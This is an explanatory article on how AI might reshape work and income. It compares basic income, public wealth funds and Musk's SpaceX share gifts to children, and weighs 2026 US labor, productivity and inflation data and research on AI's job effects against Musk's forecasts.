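The size of each payment also depends on the number of recipients. Suppose AI companies earned $1 trillion a year in profits and paid an extra 30 percent of it in tax. The $300 billion would give every American adult about $1,100 a year, or give five million displaced workers $60,000 each. Amodei's wording suggests support for people who lose out. A tax of that size could fund such support much sooner than it could fund Musk's payments to everyone.

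The investor Vinod Khosla also favors a basic income. In a 2024 essay, he argued that earlier inventions helped people use their brains, while AI replaces brainpower and could let a small elite thrive as others fall behind. Lichtenberg reports that Khosla has predicted five years of rapid productivity gains and cost cutting, then "a deflationary decade". Khosla agrees with Musk that prices will fall but thinks falling prices could deepen inequality, depending on what governments do. Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that "some sort of UBI" might help people in industries that AI wipes out.

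Universal basic capital, the alternative to a guaranteed income, would give everyone an ownership stake, such as shares or a claim on a public fund, in place of or alongside cash payments. Politicians in both parties have taken up the idea. James Talarico, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Texas in 2026, promised an "AI dividend" that would give citizens part of the AI companies' profits. He argued that people had supplied the ideas that AI uses, so "we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). Congress had already created Trump Accounts in 2025, investment accounts for children in which the government puts $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028.

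### How Alaska pays a dividend

Sanders defends his plan by pointing out that Norway and Alaska already have wealth funds. Alaska's is the more useful model because it pays residents directly.

Alaska owns much of the land that its oil comes from, so oil companies pay it royalties. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of those royalties and other mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests around the world in shares, bonds, property and other assets. The state can spend the earnings but not the principal. Under a 2018 law, the legislature can take out about 5 percent of the fund's average value over recent years and decides how much of that to pay out as dividends.

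Five percent of the Alaska fund's average value of about $80 billion is $4 billion a year, enough to pay roughly 600,000 recipients about $6,700 each. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a sixth of that, because the legislature used most of the money for public services. Alaskans may well have wanted the schools and roads.

The dividend was also less secure than many residents had assumed. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, cutting each payment from around $2,050 to $1,022. The next year, the state supreme court upheld his power to do so.

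A national fund would need to be far larger than Sanders's $7 trillion to replace wages. At a payout of 5 percent, $7 trillion would yield $350 billion a year, or about $1,300 per adult. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would take a fund of $65 trillion, roughly the value of every company listed on American stock exchanges. Paying $60,000 would take about $324 trillion. The fund's shares could grow enough to cover such payments if AI succeeds as Musk expects, but they couldn't cover them today.

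Cameron thinks the comparison with Alaska is misleading because AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for wealth funds. One important difference is that Alaska owned its oil from the start, while the federal government would have to buy OpenAI's shares, take them or receive them as a gift. The Permanent Fund also holds a wide range of investments. A fund that held only AI companies would lose heavily in an AI crash, while a more diversified one would gain less if those companies ended up with most of the world's profits.

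### The SpaceX shares

On October 18, Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its equity into a public benefit fund, which could be worth $100 billion or more. Musk replied, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," according to *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026). The next day, he promised to give "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America" in 2027.

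At $146.03 a share and with about 72 million people under 18 in the country, the gift would have been worth about $10.5 billion. That was roughly 1 percent of Musk's SpaceX holdings, according to Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*. Trump said the shares would go into Trump Accounts, EconoTimes' *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026) reports. In November, SpaceX added a share of its own for each account. By the end of that month there were four pledges:

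| Announced | Giver | Recipients | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and her husband | More than 2 million children, starting with those aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas | One share each |
| October 19 | Musk | Every "kid in America" | One share each |
| November 25 | SpaceX | Every "currently active" Trump Account | One newly issued share each |
| November 26 | Musk | "All kids in America" | Another share each, every year |

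The phrase "universal basic income" comes from a Forbes headline, which MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026) reproduces. Forbes described the gift more accurately as a step toward universal basic capital. The gift is neither universal nor an income, because adults get nothing and the children can't spend it.

One share from Musk and one from SpaceX were together worth about $255 per child at the November 25 price, or nearly $18 billion for 70 million accounts, according to *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026). The final number of recipients could be much lower, because SpaceX (2026) promised shares only to "currently active" accounts. More than 60 million of the accounts came from automatic enrollment, and parents have to claim them before they can manage them. Lin reports that SpaceX hadn't said whether unclaimed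 accounts count as active. SpaceX is due to transfer its shares in December and Musk his in June 2027, when restrictions on his stock end.

SpaceX will create about 70 million new shares for its $8.9 billion gift without raising any money, which reduces every existing owner's stake by about 0.5 percent. Musk owns around 45 percent of the company, so about $4 billion of the gift effectively comes from him and $4.9 billion from other shareholders. His own matching shares would cost him another $8.9 billion.

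Almazora (2026) reports in *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* that families can neither refuse the shares nor sell them for years, which leaves many children with a large part of their savings in one company. Lin explains that donated stock generally has to stay in the account for five years or until its childhood growth period ends, whichever comes first. After five years a family could switch to a safer investment, but the money generally has to stay in the account until the year the child turns 18. For a baby born in 2026, that is 2044, eight years after Musk expects money to stop mattering.

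Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, says gifts like these are too small to build wealth. The annual pledge makes them larger, but still far too small. A child who got one share a year for 18 years would have about $2,300 at the November price, or about $7,750 if the price rose by 7 percent a year. To draw $12,000 a year from 18 shares at Alaska's 5 percent, she would need each to be worth more than $13,000, which would make SpaceX worth about $180 trillion. A laid-off accountant without children gets nothing, whatever the share price.

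Musk wrote in October that giving shares "directly to the people is the way." This is consistent with his objection in June, which was to the government owning AI companies, not to the public owning them. But in April he had called federal checks the best remedy for AI unemployment. Unlike a check, a share that a child can't sell provides no income to a parent who has just lost her job.

### Payments and ownership compared

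The proposals differ in who takes the losses and who stays in charge:

| | Check of a fixed amount | Check funded by a tax on AI profits | Public fund | Shares held by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses if AI profits disappoint? | Taxpayers, or everyone through inflation | Recipients, unless Congress fills the gap | Recipients, with some delay if payouts follow an average | Each shareholder |
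| Who can stop the income? | Congress | Congress | Usually the legislature, as in Alaska | The company's board, by paying no dividend |
| Does it grow with AI profits? | Only if Congress raises it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who controls the machines? | The present owners | The present owners | The government gains votes | The present owners, unless the stakes are large |

AI shares tend to pay off when workers need them most. If AI replaces accountants and the owners get rich, the accountants' shares help to make up for their lost pay. A loss on the shares matters less if AI disappoints, because the accountants still have their jobs. Shares still look like the riskiest choice, and SpaceX's stock fell by almost 13 percent between Musk's October pledge and the company's announcement in November.

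That protection fails if AI takes the jobs but competition keeps AI companies' profits low. If AI customer service became very cheap, for example, most of the gain would go to the companies that buy it and to their customers. AI shares and Amodei's tax on AI companies would then bring in little, so a former call-center worker would be better off with a stake in the whole stock market or a check funded by a broad tax.

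People with savings are also better able to keep their shares. In 1992, Russia gave every citizen a privatization voucher exchangeable for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and a few investors ended up with the most valuable businesses. Alaska avoids this by paying residents a dividend and not letting them withdraw the principal. The rules on Trump Accounts delay the problem until the children grow up, but a 19-year-old who can't find work will probably sell.

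Fixed checks have the opposite weakness, because they protect people in a crash but shrink relative to the economy in a boom. A check of $12,000 is about 10 percent of GDP per adult today. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year in current dollars and Congress never raised the check, that share would fall below 4 percent after ten years. Congress could avoid this by setting the check as a share of GDP or tax revenue, which would make it behave more like a dividend.

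Under each option, someone other than the recipient would still control the income. Congress could vote to end direct payments. Shares are private property and much harder to take away, but they yield cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells. At SpaceX, Musk holds about 82 percent of the votes and so controls the board that decides on dividends.

Ownership changes who has power only if the stakes are large and carry votes. Sanders's 50 percent stake would give the government real influence over OpenAI. A fund could limit the danger of political meddling by giving up its votes. The SpaceX gift goes to individuals, but their shares carry one vote each, while the shares Musk mostly relies on for control carry ten. If all 70 million accounts qualified, the children would together own about 1 percent of the company and have about 0.2 percent of the votes.

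## Autumn 2026: Musk's softer line on jobs, and the record on jobs, output and prices

On September 29, 2026, three weeks before he promised his SpaceX shares to children, Musk told reporters at the White House that AI would change jobs more than it would destroy them. He was speaking beside President Trump after a lunch for technology executives. He said the most likely outcome by far was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. Stanciuc writes that when Musk promised everyone better medical care than his own, a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered, "Jobs have always changed," and recalled the buildings full of people who once did calculations by hand.

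Musk had used the example of those buildings on Moonshots in January and with Patel in February to explain why companies made up only of AI would beat companies with people in them. At the White House, he used it as a reason not to worry. The history supports both uses, because human calculators lost their occupation completely but could move to work that machines couldn't do.

In April, Musk had called federal checks the best remedy for "unemployment caused by AI". The two positions are consistent if jobs change for some years and disappear later, but he gave no dates at the White House. If jobs only change, most people will keep living on their wages, and it isn't clear why the government would have to pay everyone a high income.

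The setting may have influenced what Musk said, since he was standing next to a president whose party faced midterm elections five weeks later. His views also change often. In July he told The Economist that on any given day he had gone "from exhilaration to terror" about AI (Kanchwala, *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*).

Musk also cited Trump's point that unemployment had not risen and demand for workers was strong. He was right about unemployment, but the evidence for strong demand is weaker.

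### Fewer people unemployed, and fewer looking for work

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, half a point lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That rules out mass unemployment in the official sense. But the rate fell because people left the labor force, not because more of them had jobs:

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
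|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate of college graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Labor force participation rate | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 59.6% | 59.3% |
| People with a job | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| People neither working nor looking | 103.1 million | 105.3 million |

If participation had stayed at 62.5 percent and the extra people in the labor force had all been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 5.1 percent, so it matters why people left. Many baby boomers are retiring, and part of the drop may be statistical, because the bureau normally updates its population estimates each January. Participation has barely moved since January, which fits a statistical change better than a steady loss of work to AI.

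The number of discouraged workers fell by 120,000 in November, to 328,000. It should have risen if AI were making people give up looking for work. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks was 623,000 lower than a year before, so there was no surge of people who had just lost a job.

Hiring is weak, though. Payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, a pace that would push up unemployment if the labor force were growing normally.

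Job figures for a single month are not very reliable. The bureau cut its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000, and economists found the November report hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

Musk expects desk jobs to go first, so office employment is the best place to look for evidence. Employment in finance, insurance and real estate has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025. AI may have contributed, but high interest rates also reduce the work available to mortgage lenders. Unemployment among college graduates fell over the year, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse of desk work. But that figure covers only people aged 25 and over, so it excludes most people who are in or looking for their first job after college.

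### Strong growth, ordinary productivity

The U.S. economy grew by about 1.1 percent in the third quarter, an annual rate of 4.3 percent. The government first estimated the annual rate at 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upgrade to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI build-out.

Growth of this kind is better evidence of faith in AI than of what AI can do. GDP counts the construction of a data center as output as the work is done, whether or not the center is ever used. Musk's forecast is about the goods and services that machines will produce once they are running.

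Output per hour of work is a better place to look for that. It was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), about the average since 1947. Growth in the quarter itself was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but productivity in manufacturing, where robots would presumably help most, rose at a rate of only 0.3 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

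If AI had let companies make the same output with 5 percent fewer hours of work, productivity would have risen by about 5 percent. So AI can't yet have replaced labor on that scale across the economy, unless something else lowered productivity. The figure doesn't show how much of the 2.1 percent came from AI. It also leaves out some benefits, such as a free chatbot helping a patient understand a diagnosis, and it may lag behind the technology while companies learn to use it.

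The labor share comes closest to what Musk's forecast implies. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, well below their share at the start of the century. Gross domestic income is everything that people, companies and governments earn from production, and it should equal GDP. Each percentage point is about $320 billion a year, or roughly $2,000 per worker.

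AI could be part of the reason, but the workers' share was already falling in the early 2000s. The measure also leaves out what self-employed people earn. "Gross" income includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment, so heavy spending on short-lived chips can lower the workers' share even if the owners have no more to spend than before.

Still, company owners are doing well. Corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent in the year to November, less than prices did, so the typical hour of work probably buys slightly less than it did when Musk began predicting deflation.

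### Prices are rising faster, not falling

Consumer prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September, up from 3.4 percent in August, and energy accounted for much of the increase, according to CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026). Excluding food and energy, prices rose 2.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *Consumer Price Index Rises 0.6% in September as Gasoline Prices Climb* (2026).

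Prices rose another 0.4 percent in October. Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, explains that the month has no annual rate because the 2025 government shutdown left the bureau without an October 2025 index for comparison.

The Fed prefers a different index, based on what consumers buy each month, which rose 3.8 percent in the year to October. Without food and energy, the increase was 3.3 percent, the largest in three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Kamath and Musk had discussed zero interest rates, but investors expected the Fed to raise its rate on December 9 from the current range of 3.75–4 percent.

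Inflation was about 3 percent when Musk made the forecast, so it has not even slowed since. This doesn't rule out a downward effect of AI on prices. War has made fuel more expensive, data centers are competing for power and equipment, and nobody can observe what inflation would have been without AI.

One possible sign of the effect Musk expects is a drop in unit labor cost, the amount companies pay workers per unit of output. It fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter because output per hour rose faster than hourly pay, which grew at a rate of about 2.9 percent. If a bakery gives its staff a 3 percent raise and they bake 4 percent more bread an hour, each loaf costs slightly less in wages. The bakery can then cut its prices or keep the difference. So far, companies in general have not cut their prices, and a single quarter is too short to establish a trend.

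The prices of everything the country produced rose at a rate of 1.8 percent in the third quarter. Musk's rule about money and output would predict nearly stable prices if M2 is still growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, because output grew almost that fast. Output measured in current dollars grew at a rate of 6.2 percent, faster than the assumed growth in M2, so velocity must have risen.

That is well below the 3.7 percent in the consumer index, partly because it covers only the change from spring to summer and partly because it includes goods that households don't buy, such as factory equipment. Inflation can look almost normal or alarmingly high depending on the index and period, but none of these choices produces deflation. Consumer prices rose 22.0 percent over the five years ending October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending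 October 2026* (2026).

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National averages can hide a large effect on a small group. The best-known evidence of such an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied monthly records of millions of workers whose employers use the payroll firm ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, with software developers and customer service agents near the top and nursing aides near the bottom. They compared employment before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 within each age group.

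Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 6 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent. Employment of young software developers fell by close to 20 percent from its peak.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared groups within the same company in the same month, because the companies that employ many young programmers might have been struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. If a bank shrinks its whole staff by a tenth, their method filters that out and measures whether employment fell more among the bank's young customer service agents than among its young workers in less exposed jobs. They found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to those in less exposed jobs. In a November 2025 update, they put the relative decline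 at 16 percent.

Two other results make AI a more plausible cause. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, with little decline where they use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the same pattern when they left out technology companies. They suggest that AI more easily replaces what people learn from books than what they learn on the job, which would explain why a 45-year-old programmer's job is safer than a 23-year-old's.

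A 16 percent gap in this group could exist with little change in the national figures. If 3 million people aged 22 to 25 would normally work in the most exposed occupations, a 16 percent gap would be 480,000 jobs, or 0.3 percent of all jobs in the country. Many of the people affected will have found other work or gone back to school, so few of them would be counted as unemployed.

Companies seem to have done this mostly by not hiring. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) used résumés and job advertisements to follow 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. It counted a company as having adopted AI if the company had advertised for people to integrate it. After adoption, junior employment at those companies fell relative to other companies, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the difference came from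 slower hiring, which layoff counts don't measure.

### Interest rates, overhiring and taxes

ChatGPT's effects on jobs are hard to measure because of when it was released. The Fed had begun raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, technology companies had just finished a hiring spree, and a tax change that year made companies spread their deductions for software development over several years instead of taking them at once. All three would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

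In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that interest rates explain the fall in advertisements for jobs exposed to AI. They point out that the fall began in the spring of 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT, and AI can't explain a decline that started before companies had it. Google has an interest in the public not blaming AI, but anyone can check the dates.

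The comparison within companies addresses only part of this objection. Higher interest rates that squeeze a whole company affect both groups, but a company may respond to expensive borrowing by cancelling a new app first, which would hurt its junior programmers more than its junior accountants. Overhiring could also have an uneven effect if a company had taken on too many programmers in particular.

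But overhiring in technology can't easily explain a pattern that persists outside technology. Young workers in exposed jobs also didn't recover after the Fed began cutting rates in September 2024 and Congress reversed most of the tax change in July 2025, though companies may take longer to respond. Most likely, interest rates and overhiring started the decline, and AI has contributed more to it since.

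### Little effect on the workforce as a whole

Studies of the whole workforce find much less. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution tracked how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. Their index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. If an economy goes from 50 cooks and 50 drivers to 45 cooks and 55 drivers, the index is 5 percent.

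In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations changed only about one percentage point more than over a similar period when offices were adopting the internet. Some of the extra change had started before ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab has kept updating the figures, and its early 2026 results were much the same.

The index changes only when some occupations grow or shrink relative to others, so it misses changes in work or pay within an occupation. For example, it still counts a translator who now corrects machine translations for half her old fee as a translator.

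Denmark has better records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government data on their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but their earnings and hours hardly changed. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent on either. But the data end in 2024, when most people were using AI to draft emails and summarize documents rather than to complete whole projects.

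In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured each occupation's exposure by combining estimates of what AI could do with records of what people asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do. They gave more weight to work Claude did by itself. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. This agrees with the payroll study, which used different data.

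Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80 percent said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their companies over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. In the United States, a cut of that size would be a little over a million jobs, which is a serious loss but far from an end to work.

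All these studies cover weaker AI than companies have now, and most of their data stop in 2025. They are good evidence of AI's effects so far but a rather poor basis for predicting its effects in 2030.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Headlines about AI and jobs more often rely on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent. So far this year, employers have blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, more than two and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

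That total is fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even November's AI cuts would be a little over 1 percent of the usual monthly number.

The count records the reasons employers give, which nobody checks, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. A chief executive sounds more modern saying that AI lets the company run with fewer people than admitting that sales are weak or that he made a mistake by hiring too many people in 2021. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that the labor data show no sign of AI replacing workers "en masse".

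The timing also looks odd for a technology that spreads gradually. Employers had blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts by the end of July. They blamed it for fewer than 9,000 more over the next three months, then almost 21,000 in November alone, a jump that a few large companies can produce.

Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply staff by 20 to 30 percent through automation. Announced job cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later, so this plan probably accounts for a large part of the month's total. But the company has until 2030 to make the cuts, and it may make many of them by not replacing people who leave.

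AI's effect on jobs may still be changing. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that the companies citing AI now include "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". If AI displaces office workers in large numbers, insurance is one of the industries where it would start. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their most on record.

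Announced job cuts for all reasons were 41 percent lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, and employers' hiring plans were up 36 percent. The fall in cuts is weaker evidence against job losses from AI than it appears, because the 2025 total included huge cuts in the federal government, many of them by Musk's DOGE. Government cuts have since fallen by 92 percent, which accounts for more than half of the overall decline. Without government, the total is down by a little under a quarter. The end of the DOGE cuts also raises AI's share of layoffs by shrinking the total.

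### How Musk's dated forecasts are doing

Musk has made enough predictions with dates to allow a rough score as of December 5, 2026:

| Forecast | When he made it | Due | Evidence so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another interest rate increase could cause deflation | September 2022 | The following months | The Fed kept raising rates, and prices were up 5% by March 2023 | Missed |
| Optimus in low-volume production | Before 2025 | 2025 | Early production in October 2026 | Missed |
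| Optimus in production at scale, "hopefully" | November 2025 | End of 2026 | In October, Musk said full pace was at least a year away | Missed |
| AI able to do everything a person does at a computer ("digital human emulation") | February 2026 | End of 2026 | No agreed test | Not yet due |
| Double-digit economic growth | December 2025 | Late December 2026 to late June 2027 | 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter | Not yet due |
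| Output outgrows the money supply, bringing deflation | November 2025 | About late 2028 | Prices up 3.7% in the year to September | Not yet due |
| Triple-digit growth "possible" | December 2025 | About 2030 | None | Too vague to score |
| Money stops mattering | July 2026 | 2036 | None | Not yet due |
| Work becomes optional | November 2025 | 2035 to 2045 | 59.3% of people aged 16 and over have a job | Not yet due |

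None of these forecasts by Musk has come true yet, but only the ones about robots and interest rates have come due. The major economic forecasts still have time.

Musk's deadline for digital human emulation is less than four weeks away. He proposed no test for it, and the result will be easy to dispute. Employment figures can't settle the question, since companies may take years to adopt an AI that could already do the work. A fair test would be to give an AI a series of ordinary remote jobs for several months, with the same instructions a new employee gets, and see whether the managers would keep it.

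Double-digit growth is easier to check, provided that Musk means growth over a full year, which he didn't specify. Single quarters can mislead. In the summer of 2020 the economy grew at an annual rate of about 35 percent because businesses were reopening after the lockdowns. Over a full year, growth is roughly the sum of growth in hours worked and growth in output per hour. The forecast will almost certainly fail, because hours are rising slowly and productivity growth would have to reach nearly 10 percent, more than four times its present rate, within a few months.

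Musk's deflation forecast could come half true. His three-year date was for when output would start to grow faster than money. That nearly happened in the third quarter, but prices kept rising. If output growth does overtake money growth and prices still don't fall, he will have been wrong about prices, which matter more to people with a mortgage or a grocery bill.

Musk's prediction that work will become optional will be the hardest to check, because the share of people with jobs would fall whether people chose not to work or couldn't find work. If that share falls, the figure to watch will be the income of the people who have stopped working.
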